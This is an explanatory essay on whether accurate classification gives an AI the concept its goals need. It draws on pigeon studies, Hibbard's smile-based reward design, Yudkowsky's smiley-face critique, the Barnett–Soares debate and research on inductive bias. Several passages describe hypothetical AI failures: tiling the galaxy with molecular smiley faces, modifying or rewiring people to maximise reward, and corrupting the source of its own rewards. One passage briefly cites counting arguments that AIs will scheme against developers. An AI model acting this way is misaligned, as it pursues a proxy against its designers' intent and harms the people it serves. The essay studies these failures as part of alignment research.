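# Does reliable classification give an AI the concept its goals need to refer to?

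## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Value specification is the part of it that deals with giving an AI an objective that picks out the outcomes its designers want. Most objectives worth giving mention things in the world, so the AI needs some grasp of those things. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) adapt the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround": "No (AI system) may injure a human being", or stand by while one comes to harm. They argue that designers can give a system exactly this law only if the system shares the concepts in it, because designers have no way to tell a system without a concept of injury or harm what to avoid.

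Cappelen and Dever use injury and harm as examples. "Human being" looks like the easy part of the law, since machines have been recognizing people in pictures for years. Suppose a system sorts humans from everything else as accurately as people do, and its designers write its objective in terms of the category it sorts by. Is the objective now about humans, in the sense the designers meant? AI researchers and philosophers give quite different answers, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing four things: sorting cases correctly, having a concept, having that concept refer to what the designers meant, and having goals that use the concept. A system can do any of the first three without doing the next.

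### Sorting without the concept

A classifier is a system that indicates whether an input falls under a category. Pigeons are good classifiers. In 1964 the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at photographs with people in them, and nothing for pecking at the rest. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes how the birds carried the distinction over to photographs they had never seen. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that the pigeons had formed "a broad and complex concept".

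Weisman and Spetch, in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects*, think it is premature to conclude from this sorting that pigeons have a concept of a person. Nobody had shown that the birds responded to a picture of a person as they would to a person. Photographs suit primate eyes, which have three types of colour receptor, while birds have at least four. In later experiments with computer-modelled faces, pigeons told male from female by surface texture and not by shape, which suggests that they may not have seen the pictures as faces. Pigeons could still have a concept of a person, but the sorting alone is poor evidence for one.

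Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, rewarded pigeons for pecking one button when they saw benign breast tissue and another when they saw malignant tissue. The birds' accuracy rose from 50 per cent, which is chance, to about 85 per cent in 15 days. They then scored 85 per cent on new slides, against 87 per cent on familiar ones. Pooling the votes of four birds gave a score of 0.99 on slides they had by then practised on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It would still be odd to credit the pigeons with the concept of cancer, because nothing in the experiment suggests that a pigeon could work out that the tissue came from someone who is ill, or that the growth may spread.

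Another of their experiments shows why designers judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which is the share of examples kept out of training that it classifies correctly. Four pigeons trained for 80 days to classify X-ray images of breast masses, a task that radiologists also find hard. The better pair got about 80 per cent of the training images right. On the first day with new images, the four birds averaged 50 per cent because they had memorised the training images. A good test score rules out that kind of failure, and any serious version of the question about AI assumes that the classifier has one.

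A pathologist has a concept in the sense that matters for goals, and the pigeon apparently lacks one. Such a concept is a mental or computational representation that its owner can use in thought and inference as well as in sorting. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, with a role in memory, learning and decision-making. Usage varies, though. Psychologists tend to mean internal representations, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), while logicians tend to mean sets of real and possible objects, and some philosophers of mind have meant abilities to discriminate. If a concept is just an ability to discriminate, then anything that sorts reliably has the concept by definition, including the pigeons. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers now standardly treat concepts as representations,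 not abilities.

Pusch and colleagues instead reserve "concept" for groupings whose members need not look alike, such as a set of signals that all predict the same consequence. By that standard, Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons learned a perceptual category, because its members are grouped by visible resemblance.

### The concept without the intended reference

Reference is the relation between a word, concept or internal state and the thing or kind it is about. The extension of a category is everything the category applies to, including cases nobody has encountered. A test set contains only a sample of the extension, so a system that passes the test may have a good concept of something else.

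Cappelen and Dever point out that when a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", it does not follow that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Anyone who says it does needs an argument about where the output gets its meaning. The system might use its category to predict what applicants will do next year, advise the bank on how much to lend and revise that advice as new information arrives. The category could still be that of people whom the bank's former loan officers would have turned down, a group that in most years overlaps heavily with high-risk applicants. The system would then have a concept in the full sense, but the bank would be wrong about what it was a concept of.

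Metasemantics is the study of what gives something the meaning it has. The name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, which is a fact about meaning, but why it refers to him is a metasemantic question that philosophers dispute. One answer is that he fits the descriptions speakers associate with the name. Another is that he stands at the start of a chain of uses that runs down to today's speakers. The second answer is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head. On this view, a student who believes only falsehoods about Aristotle can still be talking about him.

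Cappelen and Dever add that where externalism holds, it holds because of how speakers behave. English speakers judge that a name belongs to the person at the origin of the chain, and they let experts correct them about what their words apply to. The language of a community without these habits would work differently. So whatever fixes the meaning of human words may not also fix the meaning of a network's internal states. And if some form of externalism does apply to AI systems, an engineer who could read every number inside a network might still not know what its categories are about, because that would depend partly on where the training data came from or how people use the system.

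### The right concept, and goals that do not use it

A swindler knows very well what honesty is, because his work requires him to know what an honest person would say next. His concept refers to honesty and supports many good inferences, but being honest is not one of his goals.

The same can be true of an AI. Developers first train current systems on a vast amount of human writing, and *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that these systems must therefore understand very early what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty".

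How such a system is motivated to use that understanding is a separate question. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* also separates an AI's understanding of human goals from its caring about them. It traces the division to a 2021 survey of safety problems by Hendrycks and colleagues, which has separate sections on learning values and on getting a system to internalise them.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take talk of an AI's goals. Cappelen and Dever, whose main example of a language model is the now old GPT-3, say that AI systems plausibly have no beliefs or desires. According to a footnote in *AI Survival Stories*, a reply to critics, they argue elsewhere that sufficiently sophisticated systems, including current language models, are cognitive systems in the full sense. The question about "human" needs only a modest notion of a goal, as whatever a system's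 choices steer towards.

### Three meanings that fit the same photographs

Suppose designers test a classifier on 10,000 street photographs in which every figure is either an ordinary living person or plainly something else, such as a dog or a lamp post. At least three meanings of "human" fit all the labels: whatever looks human, whatever belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*, and any being whose interests count as a person's. A classifier that gets 9,900 photographs right is 99 per cent accurate under all three meanings, and raising its accuracy to 100 per cent would not help the designers tell which one it had learned.

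In cases unlike those we meet on the street, the three no longer coincide. The last case in the table is an emulated brain, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, which might think and remember as that person did.

| Case | Looks human | Belongs to *Homo sapiens* | Interests count as a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mannequin | Yes | No | No |
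| Corpse | Yes | Yes, though dead | Disputed |
| Embryo | No, in its first weeks | Yes | Disputed |
| Patient in a permanent coma | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Emulated brain | No | No | Disputed |

The word "disputed" refers to moral disagreements among people, which no improvement in the classifier would remove. Everyone agrees that the mannequin is not a person, but ordinary testing can miss a detector's mistake about it. People who label street scenes for pedestrian detectors are sometimes told to mark mannequins, statues and posters as regions to ignore, so a detector loses no points for responding to them.

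Such differences hardly matter for a system that only labels pictures, but they matter a good deal once the category is part of a goal. For example, a rescue robot in a burning department store might be ordered to bring out every human. If its category is "looks human", it may spend its time carrying out mannequins and miss a customer who has collapsed under a pile of coats.

### The featherless biped

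A more careful test would have caught the mannequin, because it was already in the shop window. A counterexample that doesn't exist yet is harder to catch, as in an old story about Plato. According to Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated 1925), Plato won applause for defining man as a featherless two-footed animal. The philosopher Diogenes of Sinope then plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture room and announced, "Here is Plato's man." As a result, "having broad nails" was added to the definition.

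Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, reads the story as one about pointers. Among the things an Athenian was likely to see or think of, "featherless biped" picked out human beings and nothing else. Armstrong calls such a description a sufficient pointer because it singles out the intended things in the world as it stands, though it does not define them. Diogenes defeated it by adding a non-human featherless biped to the world. Adding "with broad nails" to the description fixed it for the time being, but a powerful AI, or a person with enough means and persistence, could make a non-human featherless biped that had broad nails too.

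Armstrong applies the point to proposals for what an AI should maximise, such as complexity. Complex things and things that people value currently overlap a good deal, so "complexity" can serve as a pointer to value. But an AI with complexity as its goal would have reason to produce things that are complex and worthless, and the overlap would shrink as it did so.

Unlike such an AI, the members of the Academy could rely on more than the definition. They could see that the fowl was not a man, so they knew the definition needed correcting. Much of the disagreement is about whether a trained classifier's outputs also depend on something more, or only on a much longer and more accurate definition of the same kind as "featherless biped".

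### The answers on offer

Some AI researchers hold that accurate recognition is enough, or nearly enough, to give an AI the concept its goals need. This view figured in the dispute over an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling faces. Opponents reply that the examples always fit several concepts. According to causal theories of reference, what a category refers to depends on how its use began. According to teleosemantics, a family of views, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and an AI's states get their functions from training and design. A language model might also inherit reference from the human speakers whose words it learned. Others expect humans and AI systems to arrive at the same concepts because they face the same world, while Cappelen and Dever warn that an AI's contents could be alien, with no equivalent in human thought.

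These positions differ on how well a learned concept works in new cases and when an AI optimises for it, and on whether the AI's choices use the concept it has. They also differ on who decides about the embryo and the emulated brain, which is as much a moral question as a question about meaning.

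## The view that accurate recognition is enough

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed giving an intelligent machine its values by training a classifier and using what the classifier has learned as the machine's goal. His proposal is still one of the clearest statements of the view that an AI can have goals about something if it recognises that thing well enough.

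### Learning what happiness looks like

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov's laws of robotics. Laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement, so he feared that a superintelligent machine would search its laws for loopholes, as a clever lawyer might. Attempts to build intelligence out of rules had also failed, and he doubted that anyone could build safe behaviour that way. Basic values such as avoiding pain guide how animals learn, and Hibbard wanted the basic value of intelligent machines to be the happiness of all humans.

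Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into a far more intelligent machine, which would receive positive rewards when people were happy and negative rewards when they were unhappy. This machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and those predictions would feed into its rewards. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour brings reward.

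Hibbard saw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention where it is needed. A machine designed to seek human company might force itself on people who would rather be alone, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it. He didn't define happiness or a human being, and relied on the trained recogniser to identify both.

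### A galaxy of smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile and, if so, whether a superintelligence that got its rewards from that network would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Testing would not reveal the danger, because the machine can get smiles only by pleasing people until it is able to build things molecule by molecule, which would be an easier way to get them.

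Hibbard thought the scenario absurd. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Yudkowsky and several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognisers of human expression that are more accurate than people. He argued that such a recogniser would not mistake a molecular picture for a smiling person, and that Yudkowsky should not have assumed one too poor to make distinctions that people find trivial. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley from a face, a task that even the simple neural networks of the time could learn. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) found this reaction quite reasonable.

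Hibbard calls it contradictory to assume that a machine is superintelligent and that it mistakes little pictures for people. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the machine would be confused, since a superintelligence would know the difference. In Hibbard's 2001 design, however, that knowledge does not set the machine's rewards. They come from a recogniser that a simpler machine learned earlier and that engineers then fixed in place. Both assumptions could therefore be true of different parts of one machine. Yudkowsky (2006), in his first reply, made the similar point that an AI does not inspect its code and reject it if it seems wrong, because the AI is the code. Hibbard could answer that sensible engineers would wait and install a better recogniser, which is fair if they know what mistakes to look for.

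Loosemore suggests adding a part that compares the machine's goals with what its programmers say they meant. In 2011, Yudkowsky had called this kind of checking an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire anyone without checking first.

In his second reply (2006), Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from putting them in the category someone wants. Any machine can tell a smiley face from a smiling person, since the images differ. Whether it counts both as smiles depends on which of many possible concepts it has learned from its examples. Hibbard had written that his machine would recognise humans as accurately as any human does. Yudkowsky proposed the wording "classify in the same way humans do" instead, and Hibbard accepted the change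 in his third email (2006). After that, they disagreed about whether training could get a machine to classify as people do.

### Letting people correct the machine

Hibbard's answer was to reward the machine for agreeing with people. He had already proposed this in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (Hibbard, 2004), where he replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. Some of the machine's processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with them. Other processes would learn how to act in the world, and would be rewarded for human happiness, which the recogniser would detect.

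By 2006 he had repudiated hard-wiring. One reason was that people might be happier in other physical forms if the machine still recognised them as human, but a fixed recogniser might not. The newer design is circular, though, because its recogniser is trained by the agreement of whoever it currently recognises as people. That does no harm while every case is clearly human or clearly not. But if the recogniser misclassified something else as human, that thing's agreement would also help train it.

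Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions, and imagined tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of smiley faces. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined the AI mass-producing things that resemble programmers and call hydrogen atoms happiness, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

Hibbard argued in defence that people have the same problem and manage. They constantly rely on agreement about what a word applies to, and this agreement is enough for them to know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. It could not match everyone on ambiguous cases, because people disagree about those, but he thought there was near-unanimous agreement about "human". People do nearly all agree that pedestrians are human and mannequins are not, but they agree much less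 about emulated brains.

Six years later, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that the AI would get more reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face charge, but now called it moot. Even a perfect recogniser of satisfied humans would not have prevented the failure he conceded, because the altered people could be human by everyone's standards and truly satisfied. The fault lies in the goal of maximising satisfaction.

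Hibbard's later designs still relied on learning. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then pursues goals about things in the model. Designers pick out those things with specifications, such as a person's name, address, physical description and photographs. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. It might also match the wrong thing, which would be harder to notice.

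Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, describes a 2012 design in which the agent also learns a model of each living person, shows these simulated people possible futures, and asks them how good the futures are. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that having people at one time judge outcomes at another is meant to stop the agent from corrupting the source of its rewards. If people as they are now do the judging, the agent gains nothing by making their descendants easier to please.

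### A function that answers questions

Hibbard said that nobody could run the 2012 agent in practice, but he expected machines to learn human values. He explained why in a dialogue that year with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, 2012). Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, he said, but programs based on those rules worked worse than programs that learned statistically from large amounts of text. He expected statistical learning to work better for values too, and argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied that being able to learn values does not imply being motivated by them.

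The comparison with language has held up, since statistical learning from text has produced systems that can discuss values as readily as grammar. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, showed that specifying values is easier than people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) had suggested.

MIRI's researchers had often explained the problem with stories about wishes. In one of Yudkowsky's, you want your mother out of a burning building, so you wish for her to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what its users intend, not what they literally say.

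Barnett distinguishes an AI that understands human values from an explicit function that represents them. An AI could understand values very well and still be useless as a specification, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Designers can consult a specification about any outcome and could, in principle, connect it to another system as its objective. Barnett claims that GPT-4 was close to providing one, because it could tell people whether a described outcome was good or bad nearly as well as an average person could. He expected that models handling images and other kinds of input would soon remove most of the remaining errors.

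A function of this kind handles the smiley faces much better than a recogniser trained only on photographs. If someone gives a language model a one-sentence description of a galaxy tiled with smiley faces and asks whether this is what people mean by making humanity happy, its answer will be no.

Barnett says that MIRI's researchers expected two separate difficulties: writing an explicit function that captures human values about as well as an ordinary person's judgement does, and getting an AI to maximise it. He thinks that GPT-4 made the function look much easier to get. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, that consulting it would make another AI care about them, or that value specification is completely solved. He also accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected advanced AI to have trouble understanding people. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute his account of the difficulties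 they expected, but the argument about specification does not depend on who is right about that.

### Human judgement as the standard

Hibbard and Barnett both measure success by whether a machine's judgments match those people would make in each case. Barnett calls a function adequate if it is about as good as a human, and thinks it unreasonable to demand much more.

The best argument for this standard is that human judges have no better one. People learn the word "human" by generalizing from examples and corrections, not from a definition that settles every case, and they credit one another with the concept because they mostly agree on how to apply it. It seems arbitrary to deny the concept to a machine that agrees with them just as well. Such a machine would also classify more accurately than Plato's definition, which a plucked fowl satisfies.

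Nobody can test agreement on every case. Barnett's evidence came mostly from questions whose answers people could easily judge, and Soares did not think those were the questions that mattered.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Soares argued that a model shows very little by answering everyday questions well, such as by suggesting an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part of specification was finding concepts that would still be good ones if a powerful system optimised for them. In his view, working out which futures are worth having draws on much more than people reveal when they answer ethical dilemmas, so he was not asking for a superhuman ethicist.

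Barnett replied that GPT-4 could handle moral questions far subtler than the one about Alice. He argued that if ordinary people can find the concepts Soares wants, a model that nearly matches people can nearly find them. He wanted Soares to say so if Soares thought that only extraordinary people, or nobody, could find them.

Soares answered that people cannot do it directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing an AI at whatever humans would judge worth pursuing. It then matters a great deal whose judgement the AI consults. Soares would choose careful humans over a language model's imitation of them, because small flaws in the model's picture of human reflection could lead to very different conclusions. This is a serious objection to relying on case-by-case agreement, since such flaws might never affect the answer to an ordinary test question. But people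 also reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions, so Soares needs a reason to think a model's flaws would be worse than people's own.

Another critic compared Barnett's function to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That is also a short specification of human values, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. A defender of Barnett's view replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be built into the AI and follow the AI's reasoning as it happens.

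Yudkowsky made a different objection, that designers should not start with everyday morality at all. He would rather give a powerful AI goals such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world, and he thinks human writing does not contain these goals because humans do not have them. This seems to underestimate what a model can learn, since people often tell one another to stop when asked and to leave things as they found them, and have written about both ideas at length.

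The models of 2025 and 2026 strengthen Barnett's evidence about intentions. People mostly used GPT-4 to answer one question at a time, but its successors also carry out long tasks as agents, with little supervision. Any long task involves many things that the user did not think to mention, so a system that took instructions literally would seldom finish one to the user's satisfaction. Agents still sometimes do things that their users plainly did not want, but this counts against Barnett's view of specification only if the same model would have approved of those actions if asked beforehand.

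The newer models do less to answer Soares's objection, because people can check whether a program runs but have no comparable way to check whether a distant future is worth having. Soares predicted that if developers trained the next generation of models only on text from before 1990 and asked them what superintelligent machines should do, the models would not invent the indirect approaches researchers have proposed since. Today's leading models can explain those approaches well, but they learned about them from the researchers' writing.

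## The view that examples leave the concept open

Yudkowsky objects to judging a machine by its agreement with people mainly because many different concepts fit any set of examples, so the examples alone do not determine which one the machine has learned. He argued this most fully in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. A magical category is a simple word, such as "smile" or "good", that a designer expects a machine to learn from examples, along with everything the designer wants the word to do.

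### Which images count

The argument starts from Yudkowsky's earlier distinction between telling two images apart and classifying them. It runs roughly like this:

1. An image is a positive case, such as a smile, only relative to some concept, and nothing in the pixels settles which concept that is.
2. Designers convey their concept by labelling examples. Many other concepts would give all those examples the same labels and give something else a different one.
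3. Which of these concepts a machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to generalise from the examples in one way and not another.
4. That bias may not match what the designers have in mind, and tests on examples like those used in training will not reveal the mismatch.
5. A machine could therefore pass every test and later count as a smile something that its designers would never have accepted.

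In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who has lost half their face to burns. A superintelligence would know that this person's smile is unusual, but that would not settle whether the concept includes it. Looking for a deeper category may not settle it either, because most things belong to several. An apple, for instance, is a product of evolution and something people buy and sell.

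The essay's training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The machine then becomes a superintelligence and encounters a second set of things, which include one more smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. It could classify only the new smile as positive, or the new smile and both molecular smiley faces. Both classifications fit every label in the training set.

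Most people find the first answer obviously right. Yudkowsky argues that this is because they consult their own wishes without noticing. Hibbard does not want a galaxy of smiley faces, so to him a smiley face is plainly not a smile. Yet someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. If what counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the sorting, a machine cannot learn the right boundary from labels that people chose for a different purpose.

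### Counting the concepts

Yudkowsky supports the second step by counting. He uses "concept" in a sense common in machine learning, to mean any rule that sorts inputs into positive and negative cases. If an image has three pixels, each black (B) or white (W), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible images. A rule classifies each image as positive or negative, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Suppose a designer has in mind the rule "at least two pixels are black" and labels five of the images.

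| Image | Designer's label | At least two black | Exactly two black | Right-hand pixel and another black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | No | No | No | No |
| WWB | No | No | No | No |
| WBW | No | No | No | No |
| WBB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BWB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BWW | None | No | No | No |
| BBW | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| BBB | None | Yes | No | Yes |

Three images have no label, so 2^3 = 8 rules fit all the labels, including the three rules in the table. Half of the eight classify BBB as positive, and the same is true for each of the other unlabelled images. A rule picked at random from the eight would get all five labelled images right but do no better than a coin toss on the unlabelled ones.

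If there are N possible images and n of them have labels, 2^(N−n) rules fit the labels. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) rules for sorting them. Each label halves the number of rules that fit, so getting down to a single rule would require labeling every possible image.

People and machines can learn because they do not treat all rules alike. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) borrows a textbook example about a program that learns which days are good for tennis. Four features, such as the sky and the wind, give 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible rules. If the program considers only rules that require particular values of some features and ignore the rest, it has 109 to choose from. Adding a fifth feature raises this to 325, and nine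 examples might be enough to single one out. But the program can then never learn "sunny or warm", even if that is the right rule.

The restriction on the program's rules is an inductive bias. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because a learner must rule out far more concepts in advance than its data could eliminate.

### The tank detector

*Magical Categories* also retells a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had kept out of the training set. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

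Yudkowsky called the tank story a parable that might or might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Russian or made of plywood, and the network relies on the sunshine, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much to spread it in 1992. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman noticed that Dreyfus called it a legend in one publication and told it again elsewhere in nearly the same words.

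The story of the tank-detecting network probably began as a question. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a tank-detecting network around that time and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right, and an early report from Kanal's group describes a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness. But the Army classified the project's final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have answered him.

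Modern networks are unlikely to make this mistake, because developers often brighten, darken and crop the training images at random. But one image classifier made a related mistake by identifying horses from a copyright watermark. The story also illustrates Yudkowsky's argument imperfectly, since a second batch of ordinary photographs is enough to expose the error. He was more worried about a mismatch that would show up only with things that do not exist yet.

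### A perfect concept of a smile

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds in giving a machine a concept that covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. He thinks the result would still be a disaster, because a superintelligent machine could take someone's face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. These would be smiles by Hibbard's own standard, but Hibbard wanted people to be happy, and smiles were only a sign of that.

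More accurate recognition does not solve this problem. As Yudkowsky told a commenter, a machine that pursues smiling faces will keep pursuing them even if it never confuses them with happiness. Designers who want a goal about humans should therefore ask whether "human" is itself a stand-in for what they care about. If they care about anyone whose interests count, and an emulated brain is such a being, then a perfect concept of *Homo sapiens* would still give the machine the wrong goal.

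### What the count leaves out

Yudkowsky made fun of the idea that someone could get a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Some sixteen years later, commenters on the essay pointed out that this joke had aged badly. Networks trained on chess games can now play, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, uses a neural network trained on board positions. One commenter argued that this undermines the whole essay, because the huge number of possible concepts had made Yudkowsky too pessimistic about inductive bias. Chess is an easy case, since the rules determine who has won and a network that misjudges positions will lose games. But the commenter is right that knowing how many concepts are possible does little to help us predict which one a network will learn.

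Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show this by parodying a different counting argument, that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour. They argue that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks hardly ever generalise. One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. The number of functions that fit those sums has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of them get most other sums wrong. Networks trained this way still generalise to new sums.

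Networks can represent functions that do well on the training data and badly on everything else. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, while an ordinarily trained network scored 98.5 per cent on new data.

Counting possibilities is informative only if we know something about how one of them gets chosen. A blog post, *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), explains this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how the chord is chosen. The chance is one third if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, a quarter if you choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, and a half if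 you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. In reply to a comment, the post's author adds that very few of the possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

The three-pixel example works the same way. Suppose a learner is ten times as likely to start with the designer's rule, "at least two black", as with each of the other seven rules that fit the labels. It will end up with the designer's rule 10 times out of 17, even though it is only one of the eight rules that fit. If "exactly two black" has the tenfold advantage instead, the learner will end up with the designer's rule only once in 17 times from the same labels.

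### The bias of real networks

Valle Pérez (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that neural networks are strongly biased towards simple functions. The function a network computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and typically far more settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one.

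Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this bias in what amounts to a seven-pixel version of the example above. The networks learned from labels for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such set of labels, and a function picked from these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks do much better when the target function is simple.

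The researchers measured a function's complexity by how far a program could compress the list of its 128 outputs. With each extra bit of complexity, the number of functions roughly doubles, but a network with random weights becomes roughly half as likely to compute any particular one. These effects cancel out, so the larger number of complicated functions does not make the network unlikely to compute a simple one.

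To check that the bias was responsible, they weakened it by starting some networks with larger random weights. These networks still learned all 64 labels but made many more mistakes on the other inputs when the target was simple. Their remaining bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but this was not enough to offset the number of complicated functions. Larger starting weights also led to more mistakes in networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs.

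The source of the bias is less clear. Most of it may come from the network's architecture, or it may come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with picking weights at random from all the settings that fit the training images. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training sets grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. On either account, a trained network is more likely to end up with some of the rules that fit than with others.

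Yudkowsky says that learning depends almost entirely on inductive bias. His argument requires only that a machine's bias may not match what its designers want.

### Cases unlike the training examples

A bias towards simplicity helps only when the right answer is simple. Mingard and colleagues' networks all did badly on very complicated targets, and Mingard and colleagues explain networks' success in practice partly by assuming that real data has a simple structure. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that explanations of this kind are incomplete. Classical learning theory proves that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently simple class of models and has enough data, its error rate on the training examples will probably be close to its error rate on new ones. No such theorem links a single model's simplicity to its accuracy on new cases.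 *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly concludes that identifying the networks' bias "can only be a starting point" for explaining why they generalise.

Even the classical theorems assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and so do Mingard and colleagues. Pakman and colleagues observe that how well a network generalises depends on which new cases we try, as well as on its training set. So this research helps to explain why a classifier trained on a million street photographs will be right about the next street, but it gives no reason to expect the classifier to agree with its designers about emulated brains. Belrose and Pope also leave open which patterns in its training data an AI will follow in situations unlike its training.

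In such cases, a preference for simplicity could even favour the wrong concept. "Exactly two black" is about as simple as "at least two black", and for a network that learns from photographs, "looks human" may well be simpler than "belongs to *Homo sapiens*". *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) warns that simple solutions to hard problems tend to rely on superficial features, which work in training but miss what is central to a concept.

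Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay therefore defend a revised counting argument. They weight each concept by how likely training is to produce it, and still expect the unwanted concepts to have most of the weight. Nobody has measured these weights for a concept like "human", so the argument depends heavily on a guess. Another commenter asked why the argument doesn't also rule out things that deep learning already does well. For example, AI assistants follow instructions in other languages even when they learned to follow instructions from English examples. This is evidence that networks can generalise as people want in unfamiliar conditions, although these models had already read a great deal of text in the other languages.

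Language models reject molecular smiley faces partly because their training text includes discussions of the example, which people have been writing about online since 2006. That text also includes many explanations of what people want and why, which labelled photographs do not provide. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to questions that nobody has yet had a reason to write about, just as the ancient Greeks had no reason to write about life support.

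## What causal theories of reference say about a classifier

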